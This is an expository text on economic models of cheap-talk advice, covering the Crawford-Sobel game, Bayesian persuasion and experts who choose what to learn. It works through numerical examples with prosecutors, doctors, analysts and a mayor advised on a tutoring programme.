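# Cheap-talk advice from experts who choose what to learn

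## How unverifiable advice works, and where the learning stage comes in

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is costless, nonbinding and impossible for the listener to verify. Much professional advice fits this description. A bank's research department tells clients which shares to buy, or a regional manager tells headquarters how large a plant to build, and the listener can't trace the recommendation back to the evidence. Economists model such advice as a game between an expert, who knows something and sends a message, and a decision-maker, who hears it and takes an action that matters to both. The two want somewhat different things, so the expert has a reason to shade the message and the decision-maker has a reason to discount it.

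In the original models, the expert already has his knowledge when the game begins. Real analysts and managers have to acquire theirs, choosing where to look and when to stop, so a later family of models adds a learning stage before the advice. What the expert chooses to learn changes what the decision-maker can believe. The effect depends on who sees the learning, what it costs, how finely the expert can choose what to learn, and how many experts speak. All these models build on the original game, so this section explains that game first.

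### An expert who already knows

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set up the game that the rest of the literature modifies. They analyze a broad class of preferences, including a special case that can be solved fully by hand. In this case, the state θ is a fact unknown to the decision-maker, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The expert observes θ exactly and sends her a message, and she then chooses a number y as her action. Her loss is (y − θ)², so she wants the action to match the state. His loss is (y − θ − b)², so he wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, the bias, which both of them know. For the regional manager, θ might be the capacity that local conditions justify, and b the extra capacity he wants because he likes running a large division.

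An equilibrium consists of a reporting rule for the expert, a response rule for the decision-maker and her beliefs about the state θ. In every state the expert sends the message that minimizes his loss, given how she responds to each message. After every message she takes the action that minimizes her expected loss, given her beliefs. Her beliefs after any message he actually uses follow from his reporting rule by Bayes' rule. With a squared loss, her best action is the posterior mean, the average value of the state given what she has heard. If she learns from a message only that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.4, she chooses 0.3.

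The game always has an equilibrium in which advice is worthless, which game theorists call babbling. The expert loses nothing by sending noise if the decision maker ignores every message, and she is right to ignore noise. She chooses 1/2 whatever he says, and her expected squared error is the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12. The expected squared error that remains after advice is called the residual variance, and it is lower when the advice is more precise.

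Complete honesty is never an equilibrium when b is above zero. If the decision maker took every report at face value, an expert who saw 0.5 would say 0.5 + b, so she would be wrong to trust the reports. This result depends on the expert being able to exaggerate slightly. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes on cheap talk (Wolitzky, 2024), illustrates this with an example in which θ takes only the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so the smallest lie moves the action by 1/4. An expert with a bias of 3/16 still lies, because the lie leaves the action 1/16 from his ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would leave the action further from his ideal than the truth would, so honesty is an equilibrium. With a fine enough grid, the same bias would rule out honesty again.

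Advice between babbling and honesty is vague, and the expert can in effect report only which interval θ lies in, however rich his vocabulary. Take any two actions, y₁ < y₂, that he can bring about with some message. He prefers whichever is nearer to his ideal, θ + b, so he prefers y₂ exactly when θ + b exceeds the midpoint (y₁ + y₂)/2. He therefore prefers y₁ when θ is below a single cut point and y₂ when it is above. Because this holds for every such pair, the states that lead to any one action form an unbroken interval.

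The number of intervals is also limited. At the cut point between two neighbouring actions, the expert's ideal is halfway between them. The decision-maker takes the lower action when told that θ is no higher than the cut point, so that action is also no higher than the cut point and is at least b below the expert's ideal. The higher action must then be at least b above the ideal. Neighbouring actions are therefore at least 2b apart, so only finitely many fit between 0 and 1.

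To find the lengths, write the cut points as t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. The decision-maker's action for each interval is its midpoint, and an expert who sees exactly tᵢ must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side:

tᵢ + b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiply by four, rearrange, and the result is

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The expert is biased upward, so at the border between two equal intervals he would claim the higher one. He stops preferring the higher claim only if the upper interval is long enough that its midpoint overshoots what he wants. Low reports are therefore more precise than high ones.

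The same arithmetic determines how many intervals fit. If the lowest has length ℓ, then j of them add up to jℓ + 2bj(j − 1), which must equal 1. A positive ℓ exists only if b < 1/(2j(j − 1)). Two messages need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12 and four need one below 1/24. If the bias is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses these thresholds to study how public news changes what an adviser will reveal.

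When b = 1/20, three messages are possible, since 2 · 3 · 2/20 = 0.6 is below 1, but four are not, since 2 · 4 · 3/20 = 1.2. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and adding 4b = 3/15 each time gives 5/15 and 8/15. An interval of length ℓ leaves a variance of ℓ²/12, and θ falls in it with probability ℓ, so the residual variance is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the three intervals. This is (8 + 125 + 512)/(12 · 3375) = 43/2700, or about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice. An expert who can distinguish only three cases therefore removes about four fifths of the error. Jain and Roy's general formula, 1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3, splits the residual variance into two parts. With three messages, 1/108 would remain even if the intervals were equal, and the bias adds 1/150 by making them unequal.

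### Which equilibrium to expect

Room for three messages does not oblige anyone to use three. With b = 1/20 the game has these equilibria:

| Messages | Cut points | Actions | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 1/2 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/5, 7/10 | 7/300 ≈ 0.023 |
| 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 43/2700 ≈ 0.016 |

In general, if an equilibrium with some number of intervals exists, so does one with each smaller number. Crawford and Sobel's proof of their existence theorem contained mistakes, but the theorem is correct. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample to the faulty steps and a corrected proof.

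Before the expert has learned anything, he and the decision-maker agree on which of these equilibria is best. Her action is the posterior mean, so it is right on average, and the cross term in the expansion of (y − θ − b)² has an expected value of zero. His expected loss is therefore the residual variance plus b². No message can change b², so he, like her, wants the residual variance to be as low as possible. At b = 1/20, his expected loss is 0.018 with three messages and 0.086 with babbling.

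The argument that both sides prefer the finest equilibrium holds only before the expert sees the state. An expert who sees θ = 0.4, for example, wants an action of 0.45. With three messages, the closest action he can get is 0.3, whereas babbling would have given him 0.5, which is closer to what he wants. This limitation matters less in models with a learning stage, because the expert chooses what to learn while he still shares the decision-maker's interest in precision.

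Applied papers usually assume the finest equilibrium, and Antić and Persico report that the usual justification is this advance agreement. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) propose a sharper test, "no incentive to separate", in *Selecting Cheap‐Talk Equilibria*. It requires that an expert who sees the lowest possible state should not wish he could prove it. The test has some appeal because an expert who always wants higher actions should be believable when he reports the lowest state. With b = 1/20, an expert who sees θ = 0 wants the action 1/20, and proving the state would get him 0, a miss of 1/20. With three messages he gets 1/15, a miss of only 1/60, so he would rather not prove the state. With two messages he gets 1/5 and misses by 3/20, and with babbling he misses by 9/20, so only the three-message equilibrium passes. Under a regularity condition that the uniform case satisfies, only the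 finest equilibrium passes.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, add two more arguments for informative equilibria. They restrict both players to monotonic strategies, in which higher states go with higher messages and higher messages with higher actions. Under this restriction and a regularity condition, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only one equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other's last move converge on it.

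These arguments all need some assumption about how people use words, and without one babbling remains possible. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that economists' tests for costly signals, such as the intuitive criterion, cannot choose among equilibria when messages are free. Jain and Roy acknowledge that their results fail if the players babble after the reports that matter. Choosing the finest equilibrium is a reasonable convention, but it means that claims about how much advice conveys usually describe how much it could convey.

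### Adding the learning stage

When the expert has to find things out, the game runs in four steps:

1. The expert, who so far knows no more than the decision-maker, chooses an experiment, a rule linking each state to the result he will see.
2. He sees the result.
3. He sends a message.
4. The decision-maker acts.

An experiment can be as crude as a yes-or-no test of whether θ exceeds 1/2, or as fine as observing θ exactly. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, lets the expert divide the range of states into any finite number of cells and learn which cell θ is in, at a cost that rises as the cells get finer. A market researcher makes a similar choice when deciding which survey questions to ask customers. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study a state with only two values and let the expert run any experiment at no cost. When an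 experiment leads to several possible equilibria, they assume that the players reach the one the expert likes best.

Equilibrium now also requires that the expert choose the experiment that is best for him. How demanding this condition is depends on what the decision-maker sees. Learning is overt when she sees which experiment he ran or how much he learned, though not the result. It is covert when she sees neither. Under overt learning, changing the experiment changes how she interprets his messages. Under covert learning, she cannot react to a change she does not see, so he takes her response to each message as fixed and chooses the best experiment given those responses.

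Suppose again that b = 1/20, and that the decision-maker sees the expert choose the yes-or-no test at 1/2. The decision-maker takes action 1/4 if the expert reports "low" and 3/4 if he reports "high". After a low result, the expert's ideal action is 0.30 on average, much closer to 1/4 than to 3/4, so he reports truthfully. After a high result, he has no reason to say "low". The test therefore meets the credibility condition, because truthful reporting is the expert's best choice whatever he has learned.

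Now suppose the expert can learn secretly and at no cost. She expects the same test and answers as before, but he observes θ. Whenever θ lies between 0.45 and 0.5, his ideal action is above 1/2, the midpoint of her two actions, so he says "high". She foresees this and lowers both actions, which moves his cut point down to 0.425. These adjustments continue until the cut point settles at 2/5, which gives the two-message equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel game. An expert who can secretly learn everything at no cost is therefore in the same position as one who knew θ from the start. Lyu and Suen likewise describe the Crawford–Sobel game as one in which the expert can commit neither to an experiment nor to honest reporting. Learning costs put some limit on secret learning, as does making the experiment observable. The overt test leaves a residual variance of 1/48, slightly below the 7/300 left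 by the cut point at 2/5, so an expert who knows less can give better advice.

### Showing, proving and binding

Overt and covert learning differ only in whether the expert can show which experiment he ran. He may also be able to prove its result, and he may be able to commit, before learning anything, to a rule for reporting it. Papers often give the expert all three of these abilities or none. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) separates them in a similar way, into a public choice of experiment, full disclosure, and results that the expert cannot fake.

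The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor faces a judge who considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses an investigation and must by law report its full outcome.

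If the investigation reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 · 3/7 = 0.6, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor cannot raise this figure, because the judge needs at least one guilty defendant for every innocent one she convicts, and only 30% are guilty. The 0.6 is his commitment payoff, which is what he gets when he can bind himself in advance. The judge understands the design but gains nothing from it, because she decides correctly 70% of the time, as she would by acquitting everybody.

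Without the legal duty, the prosecutor can say what he likes, so he will report guilt even when the investigation points to innocence. More exactly, every message he uses must bring the same chance of conviction, or he would send only the most effective one. The judge's belief in guilt averages 0.3 across the messages, so at least one message leaves it below 0.5, and she acquits after that one. She must therefore acquit after all the others too, and the conviction rate is zero, as Kamenica and Lin (2024) also report in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. This argument holds for any investigation, so letting the judge see which one he ran does not help him. It does require a single prosecutor, because a judge with two could compare their reports.

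Kamenica and Gentzkow show that proof makes binding unnecessary if the judge knows which investigation took place and the prosecutor can withhold the result but not forge it. If the prosecutor withholds the result, the judge infers that it pointed to innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same reasoning to defend their assumption in practice, noting that medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone and that a tobacco company that commissions outside research finds it hard to distort the results afterwards.

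Arieli and Stewart also drop the public experiment. In their model the expert runs tests privately and chooses which results to show the decision-maker, who does not know how many he ran. He can still reach the commitment payoff if he is always able to run at least one test, and if the decision-maker has some justifiable response that he likes no better than anything she does in the commitment solution. For the prosecutor, acquittal is such a response. Their construction can be applied to a prosecutor who can run a test either once or twice, with equal chances, and who shows a result pointing to guilt if he has one. The test must now be stricter, pointing to guilt for an innocent defendant with probability 0.32 instead of 0.43. A judge who took such a result at face value would put the probability of guilt at 57%, but a judge who allows for a discarded first attempt puts it at exactly 50%,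 and she convicts 60% of the time as before.

Advice can also be partly verifiable. Escudé (2023), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, describes how verifiable it is by listing the messages open to the expert after each finding. The messages are cheap talk if the list is the same whatever he finds, and he has to be honest if it contains only the truth. Escudé's expert learns for free and unseen about a state that is either high or low, and wants the decision-maker to believe that it is high. If he can prove some news more favorable than her initial belief, he passes on everything he has learned, though he still chooses what to learn. If he cannot, learning and telling nothing is as good for him as any other equilibrium. Surprisingly, the decision-maker does best when the expert can prove only that the state is certainly high. In the prosecutor's case, only conclusive proof of guilt would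 count, so he would investigate fully, and the judge would convict the guilty 30% and nobody else.

Unlike the prosecutor, an expert who wants the same thing in every state can sometimes gain from cheap talk. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid, with two equally likely states, 1 and 2. The decision-maker can take action 1, take action 2 or do nothing, and she acts only if she is at least three quarters sure that her action matches the state. The expert gets 2 from action 2, 1 from action 1 and 0 if she does nothing, which is what she does without advice. Suppose he always says "2" in state 2, and in state 1 says "2" a third of the time and "1" otherwise. On hearing "1" she is certain of the state and takes action 1. On hearing "2" she is exactly three quarters sure that the state is 2, and she takes action 2 half the time and does nothing otherwise. Either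 message gives him 1 on average, so he has no reason to lie. If he could bind himself to this rule, he would average 5/3, since she could then take action 2 every time she heard "2". Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because the expert has to mix his messages at rates that depend on a state he does not care about, and a slight private preference over actions could well determine his messages instead.

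Kamenica and Lin show that in games with finitely many states and actions, leaving aside knife-edge cases, an expert gains from the power to commit exactly when the best experiment under commitment involves chance, as the prosecutor's 3/7 does. If the best experiment instead gives a fixed result in each state, the action that follows must be the one the expert likes best in that state among those his messages can bring about. Otherwise he could gain by occasionally sending the message for a better action, too rarely to change how the decision-maker responds. Since he already gets the action he likes best, he has no reason to misreport and doesn't need commitment. With two actions and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences, and with three actions for about one in 27. Kamenica and Lin apply the result to a school that grades its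 students for employers. If the school's ideal policy gives the same grade to students who are alike in everything that matters, it loses nothing by leaving grading to its teachers' discretion. If it gains by announcing a binding policy, its ideal policy must be unfair, in that it sometimes gives such students different grades.

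## Why an expert who knows less can be easier to believe

The more an expert knows, the better his advice could be, but the more chances he has to misreport. *Strategic Learning and Information Transmission* (Frug 2014) gives a medical example. A patient is equally likely to be healthy (state 0), mildly ill (state 1) or severely ill (state 2). She has to decide how much to spend on treatment, and her best level of spending equals the state. Her doctor agrees with her if she is healthy, but if she is ill he wants her to spend one unit more than is best for her. Both have squared losses. A doctor who knows the state can credibly say whether she is ill, but not how ill, because he would call a mild illness severe to get her to spend 2.

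Now suppose the doctor has only one test, which shows whether the illness is severe. After a negative result, the patient is equally likely to be healthy or mildly ill, and an honest report leads her to spend 1/2. If the doctor claimed that the illness was severe, she would spend 2, which is what he wants if she is mildly ill but far too much if she is healthy. His expected loss is 2 if he lies and 1.25 if he tells the truth, so he is honest. The patient can now believe a diagnosis of "severe", because a doctor who can't tell whether she is healthy or mildly ill expects to lose by exaggerating. She is no better off overall, since her expected squared error is 1/6 with either doctor. But with more states, she can do much better with an expert who knows less.

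### The credibility condition

Take again the uniform state and squared losses of the Crawford–Sobel game, and suppose the expert's experiment leaves him with a posterior mean of m. His expected loss from an action y is then

(y − m − b)² + the variance of θ given what he has learned.

No message can change the variance, so the expert cares only about how far the action is from his ideal, m + b. If the decision-maker believes an honest report, she chooses m, which is b below that ideal. He would prefer any action between m and m + 2b, because these are closer to his ideal, and he never wants an action below m. He therefore reports truthfully if the next available action above m is at least 2b away, since actions further up are even less attractive.

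In Wolitzky's example with four possible states, an expert with a small bias still reports honestly because even the smallest lie would move the action by 1/4, too far for him to gain from it. An expert who can't tell nearby states apart is in the same position even when the states form a continuum. He still wants an action b higher than the decision-maker does, but any lie he could tell would move the action by a large amount.

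When the expert learns only which interval contains θ, the actions are the midpoints of the intervals. The distance between two neighbouring midpoints is half the combined length of their intervals, so the condition that neighbouring actions be at least 2b apart means that any two neighbouring intervals must have a combined length of at least 4b. Ivanov (2015) derives the condition in this form in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*.

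Crawford and Sobel's perfectly informed expert is harder to keep honest, because he must not want to claim the next interval even when he sees a state at the very top of his own. An expert who learns only which interval the state is in never knows that he is near the top. Ivanov points out that in any Crawford–Sobel equilibrium this expert strictly prefers the action meant for his interval, so the intervals can be made finer before he starts to lie.

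### Ten intervals, and an eleventh

With b = 1/20, the actions must be at least 1/10 apart. Suppose the expert learns only which of ten equal intervals contains θ. Honest reports then lead to the actions 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, which are exactly 1/10 apart. An expert who learns that θ is between 0.3 and 0.4 wants an action of 0.40. Telling the truth leads to 0.35 and claiming the next interval leads to 0.45, so he misses by 0.05 either way, and the usual assumption is that an indifferent expert tells the truth. The residual variance is (1/10)²/12 = 1/1200. With a perfectly informed expert who has the same bias, it is 43/2700, about nineteen times as much.

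If this expert knew θ exactly and the decision-maker still trusted him, he would report honestly when θ was between 0.30 and 0.35 and exaggerate when it was between 0.35 and 0.40. Since he knows only that θ is between 0.30 and 0.40, he must send the same message in both cases, and exaggerating would lose him as much in the lower half as it would gain him in the upper half.

The expert also does better when he knows less. With ten intervals, his expected loss (the residual variance plus b²) is 1/300, or about 0.003, compared with 0.018 for a perfectly informed expert. Before learning anything, he would therefore choose the coarse experiment if the decision-maker could observe his choice.

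With eleven equal intervals, the midpoints are only 1/11 apart. If the expert reports honestly, the action is still 0.05 from his ideal, but if he claims the next interval, it is now only 0.041 away. If the decision-maker took his reports at face value, he would exaggerate in every interval except the top one, so she can't. He can still report credibly which group of neighbouring intervals θ is in, provided that each group is larger than the one below it. His best option is to report four groups, made up of one, two, three and five intervals. For instance, an expert who learns that θ is in the third interval wants an action of 0.277. Reporting the true group gets him 0.182, and reporting the next group would get him 0.409, which is further away.

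For b = 1/20, the table shows how the advice changes as the expert learns more. Each row describes the most precise equilibrium in which he always sends the same message after a given result.

| What the expert learns | What he can credibly report | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| Which half θ is in | Everything he knows | 0.0208 |
| Which of 5 equal intervals | Everything he knows | 0.0033 |
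| Which of 10 equal intervals | Everything he knows | 0.0008 |
| Which of 11 equal intervals | 4 groups, of 1, 2, 3 and 5 intervals | 0.0101 |
| Which of 20 equal intervals | 4 groups, of 2, 4, 6 and 8 intervals | 0.0083 |
| Which of 100 equal intervals | 3 groups, of 15, 33 and 52 intervals | 0.0150 |
| θ exactly | 3 intervals, of lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 | 0.0159 |

With up to ten intervals, the expert passes on everything they learn to the decision-maker. Adding an eleventh makes the residual variance about twelve times larger. After that, extra knowledge sometimes helps a little, as in the row for twenty intervals, because a finer set of intervals can be easier to sort into suitable groups. But the residual variance never returns to near 1/1200, and it approaches the Crawford–Sobel value as the intervals shrink.

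### Results for analysts and organizations

In the accounting paper *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, Fischer and Stocken (2001) studied how the quality of an expert's information affects the quality of his communication when his interests differ from the listener's. They found that the relationship is not monotonic, and that communication is best when the expert's information is imperfect. They suggest applying the model to a share analyst who advises investors about a firm's value. In the version Ivanov describes, the expert sees only which interval contains the state, as in the example above. Ivanov notes that Green and Stokey also found that better information for the expert does not always help the listener, and that Austen-Smith showed this in the Crawford–Sobel setting.

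The result contrasts with Blackwell's theorem, roughly that a person who decides alone does at least as well with more precise information. In his survey *Strategic Accounting Disclosure*, Stocken (2012) explains that the theorem fails when several people with different aims interact, and cites his work with Fischer as an example in which better information for the expert can leave both sides worse off. He observes that accounting standards, including the American statement of accounting concepts issued in 2010, nevertheless seem to assume that more precise information is more useful. That assumption would be right if firms cared only about being useful to investors, but the table shows that it can be badly wrong for an analyst with a stake in the price.

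In *Informational control and organizational design*, Ivanov (2010) studied how a decision-maker can best limit the precision of her expert's information without learning its content. He found the best interval structure for the uniform-quadratic case, and used the analysis to reverse an earlier result that favored delegating decisions to a perfectly informed expert.

The best structure follows from the requirement that neighbouring intervals have a combined length of at least 4b. With b = 1/20, each neighbouring pair must cover at least 1/5 of the range, so there can be at most ten intervals, because five pairs fill the whole range. Given ten intervals, equal lengths are best, because the residual variance depends on the sum of the cubed lengths, and unequal lengths raise that sum. So 1/1200 is the lowest residual variance that any set of intervals can achieve at this bias, though this argument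 doesn't cover experiments whose results are not intervals.

For other biases, equal intervals are not always best. The largest number of equal intervals that keeps the expert honest is 1/(2b), rounded down. If that number is odd, equal intervals are best. If it is even and 1/(2b) is not a whole number, one more interval fits as long as the lengths alternate between short and long. With b = 1/5, for example, the expert would honestly report which half θ is in, leaving a residual variance of 0.0208. He would also be honest about three intervals of lengths 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, since each neighbouring pair covers 4/5, which is exactly 4b. The actions are then 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the residual variance falls to 0.0193. The extra interval raises the variance if the short intervals have to be very short, because the long ones then leave too much error. With b = 0.24, the lengths would be 0.04, 0.92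 and 0.04, which is much worse than two halves.

A perfectly informed expert with a bias of 1/5 can credibly report only whether θ is in the bottom tenth, which leaves a residual variance of 0.061. When the bias is above 1/4, letting the expert learn only which interval contains θ doesn't help, because even two intervals that cover the whole range have a combined length below 4b. Informative advice is therefore possible for almost exactly the same biases as in the Crawford–Sobel game, but coarse learning makes that advice more precise.

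The relative advantage of coarse learning is largest when the bias is small. The coarse expert can then use about 1/(2b) intervals of length 2b, which leave a residual variance of about b²/3, the approximation in Ivanov's 2015 paper. A perfectly informed expert can use only about √(1/(2b)) messages, which by Jain and Roy's formula leave a residual variance of about b/3, larger by a factor of roughly 1/b. With b = 1/100, the coarse expert can report which of fifty intervals contains θ, while a perfectly informed expert can distinguish only seven, and the residual variance is 99 times lower with the coarse expert. The absolute gain is small because both kinds of advice become very precise as the bias disappears.

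### How the coarse experiment could fail

The decision-maker needs a good estimate of the bias b to choose the right number of intervals. Suppose she chooses ten because she believes b is 0.05, but it is really 0.051 and the expert knows this. He will exaggerate if she believes his reports. Once she understands his incentives, he can at best credibly tell her which of four groups the true interval is in, where the groups contain one, two, three and four intervals. The residual variance is then 1/120, ten times what she planned for.

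A decision-maker who is unsure of the expert's bias should choose too few intervals rather than too many. Nine equal intervals keep the expert honest for any bias up to 1/18, or about 0.056, and leave a residual variance of 1/972, only about a quarter more than ten intervals would. With nine, the expert also strictly prefers to be honest, whereas with ten he is exactly indifferent.

A harder problem is that the decision-maker has to know what the expert has learned. In Ivanov's 2010 model she chooses what he learns, and Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani point out in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (2016) that she does so at no cost. In practice, the expert often decides how much to learn. A client may ask her bank for a broad rating of a company, but she can't easily stop its analysts from studying the company in detail before they rate it.

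The expert has a strong incentive to secretly learn more than the decision-maker expects. Suppose she expects the ten-interval experiment with b = 1/20 and takes his reports at face value, but he learns θ exactly. He then reports whichever interval leads her to the action closest to θ + 0.05, his preferred action. He reports the next interval up whenever θ is in the upper half of any interval but the last, which happens 45% of the time. His expected loss falls from 0.0033 to 0.0011, while her expected squared error nearly quadruples, from 0.0008 to 0.0031.

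As with the yes-or-no test, she would come to expect this. If learning were free and hidden, they would be back in the Crawford–Sobel game, where his expected loss is more than five times what it was with the ten intervals. The expert would be better off if he could prove that he had not looked any further, but once she trusts him he would rather look. The coarse experiment therefore helps him only if something stops him from secretly learning more.

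## What an expert chooses to learn when the choice is public and free

Suppose that something does stop the expert from secretly learning more, such as a published protocol that names the one study he will run. He can choose any study for free. He makes the choice in public, sees the result in private and then says whatever he likes. Like the prosecutor, he commits to an investigation, but he does not commit to reporting the result honestly. Lyu and Suen, who analyze this game, have in mind think tanks and news media, whose audiences rarely check whether the conclusions follow from the data.

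### Learning only what he will pass on

Lyu and Suen show that the expert needs to decide only what to learn, not how much of it to hide. Suppose he runs a study and sends the same message after two different results. He could instead have run a coarser study that lumps the two results together, and reported it honestly. The decision-maker would get the same information and act the same way. The expert would still be willing to send the message. It was his best choice after each result, and because his expected payoff is linear in his belief, it is also his best choice when he doesn't know which of the two results occurred. The same reasoning covers an expert who randomizes over messages.

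The expert in the last section, who learned which of eleven intervals contained θ but could credibly report only which of four groups it fell in, might therefore as well have learned only the group. So we can limit the search for the best experiment to those that meet the credibility condition. When learning costs money, the expert has a further reason not to learn what he will keep to himself. Kreutzkamp (2023), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Cheap-Talk Games*, finds that in efficient equilibria the expert generally reveals everything he learns.

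Lyu and Suen also show that when there are only two possible states, a study with two possible results is enough. An honestly reported study with more results is equivalent to a lottery over studies with two results each, and at least one of these gives the expert an expected payoff as high as the lottery's. Running that study alone removes some messages, which can only reduce the temptation to lie.

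### Payoffs that change with the state

Lyu and Suen let the state take two values, give the decision-maker a finite list of actions and allow the expert any payoffs. An example with invented payoffs shows how their method works. A mayor must cancel a tutoring programme, run a pilot or launch it across the city, and the programme either fails or works. She takes advice from one of three experts. The evaluator earns his living from pilots. The founder wants the programme to survive, and wants a launch if it works. The contractor earns 2 from a cancellation or a launch, and 1 more if that decision is a mistake, because he is then hired to undo it. Each cell gives the payoff if the programme fails, then the payoff if it works.

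| | Cancel | Pilot | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |
| Evaluator | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 1 |
| Founder | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Contractor | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

Let μ be the probability that the programme works. The mayor expects 3μ − 1 from a pilot and 6μ − 3 from a launch, so she cancels when μ is below 1/3, runs a pilot when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and launches when it is above 2/3. The expert's value function gives his payoff from her choice at each μ. For the evaluator, it is 0 below 1/3, 2 + μ from 1/3 to 2/3, and 3μ − 2 above 2/3. At 1/3 and 2/3 the mayor is indifferent between two actions, and we assume she picks the one the expert prefers.

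Lyu and Suen define an action's marginal incentive as the difference between its payoffs in the two states. The evaluator's marginal incentives are 0 for cancelling, 1 for a pilot and 3 for a launch, which are the slopes of the three pieces of his value function.

These slopes determine when he is honest. Suppose a study leaves him with either a lower belief μ′ or a higher belief μ″, and honest reports lead to actions a′ and a″. Write V(μ; a) for his expected payoff from action a at belief μ, and m(a) for his marginal incentive. If he holds the higher belief and reports the lower one, he gets V(μ′; a′) + m(a′)(μ″ − μ′), which must not exceed V(μ″; a″). The corresponding condition for an expert with the lower belief completes the test:

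m(a′) ≤ [V(μ″; a″) − V(μ′; a′)] / (μ″ − μ′) ≤ m(a″).

The fraction in the middle is the slope of the line joining his two payoffs. This condition serves the same purpose as the 2b spacing of actions under quadratic losses.

So m(a′) can't exceed m(a″), which means that when the programme works, the expert's payoff from the action that follows good news must improve at least as much as his payoff from the other action. The mayor's marginal incentives of 0, 3 and 6 always satisfy this. The contractor's are 1, 0 and −1, in the opposite order, so no study can make him credible.

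The loss can be large. If the two states are equally likely, a mayor without advice runs a pilot, which gives the contractor 0 and her 0.5. If he learned the truth and she believed him, he would get 2 in either state and she would average 1.5. But a contractor who finds that the programme fails gets 2 by admitting it and 3 by claiming that it works. Learning less does not help him either, because the more likely the programme is to work, the more he prefers a cancellation to a launch and the more she prefers a launch to a cancellation. Lyu and Suen prove that opposite marginal incentives block all communication at any prior, even if the two players rank the actions identically in one of the states.

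If the marginal incentives run the same way, advice is usually possible. One action dominates another if the expert prefers it at every belief at which the decision-maker would choose the other. A study then helps the expert at some priors if either no action dominates all the others or no action is the worst for him in both states. The founder meets the first condition because he prefers a launch to a pilot once μ exceeds 0.8. The evaluator always prefers a pilot, but he meets the second condition because his worst outcome is a launch if the programme fails and a cancellation if it works. The prosecutor from the first section meets neither, because conviction dominates and acquittal is the worst for him in both states.

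An expert may also rank the actions the same way in both states. Lyu and Suen show that if his marginal incentives still run in the same direction as the decision-maker's, a study can help him unless his ranking coincides with hers in one of the states. With only two actions, the rankings always coincide in one state, so such an expert can give useful advice only when there are at least three actions.

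### Finding the best experiment

Only a few studies need checking, because the expert always gains from pushing the two beliefs as far apart as possible without changing the actions that follow. Suppose the founder advises a mayor who thinks success and failure equally likely, and his study moves μ to either 0.4 or 0.9. He reports the result honestly, she runs a pilot at 0.4 and launches at 0.9, and his average payoff is 2.6. If the study instead moved μ to 1/3 or 1, she would still pilot at the lower belief and launch at the higher one, but his average payoff would rise to 2.75 because the launch would go ahead only when the programme works. The best study therefore leads only to beliefs of 0 or 1, or to beliefs at which the decision-maker is about to switch actions.

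Lyu and Suen's procedure then runs as follows.

1. Take every pair of such beliefs with one on each side of the prior. Assume that the decision-maker breaks ties as the expert prefers, compute his average payoff for each pair, and work down from the highest until one passes the credibility test.
2. Return to the pairs that promised more but failed. For each, let her randomize between her two tied actions after one of the messages, with just enough weight on the one he likes less that he no longer gains by sending that message falsely. Keep the best pair that passes.
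3. For any pair that still promises more, let her randomize after both messages.
4. Compare the best results of these steps with his payoff from no advice.

Randomizing can only lower the expert's payoff for a given pair, so the procedure can skip any pair whose payoff before randomizing is lower than that of a pair already found to be credible. Step 3 matters only for experts whose payoffs depend on the state. For other experts, Lyu and Suen show that randomizing after both messages is never best.

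Suppose the evaluator advises a mayor who puts the chance of success at 0.2. Without advice, she would cancel and his payoff would be 0. Three pairs of beliefs are available.

| Beliefs after the study | Payoff if she breaks ties his way | Is he honest? | Payoff if she randomizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/3 | 1.4 | No | 0 |
| 0 and 2/3 | 0.8 | No | 0.4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.2 | Yes | not needed |

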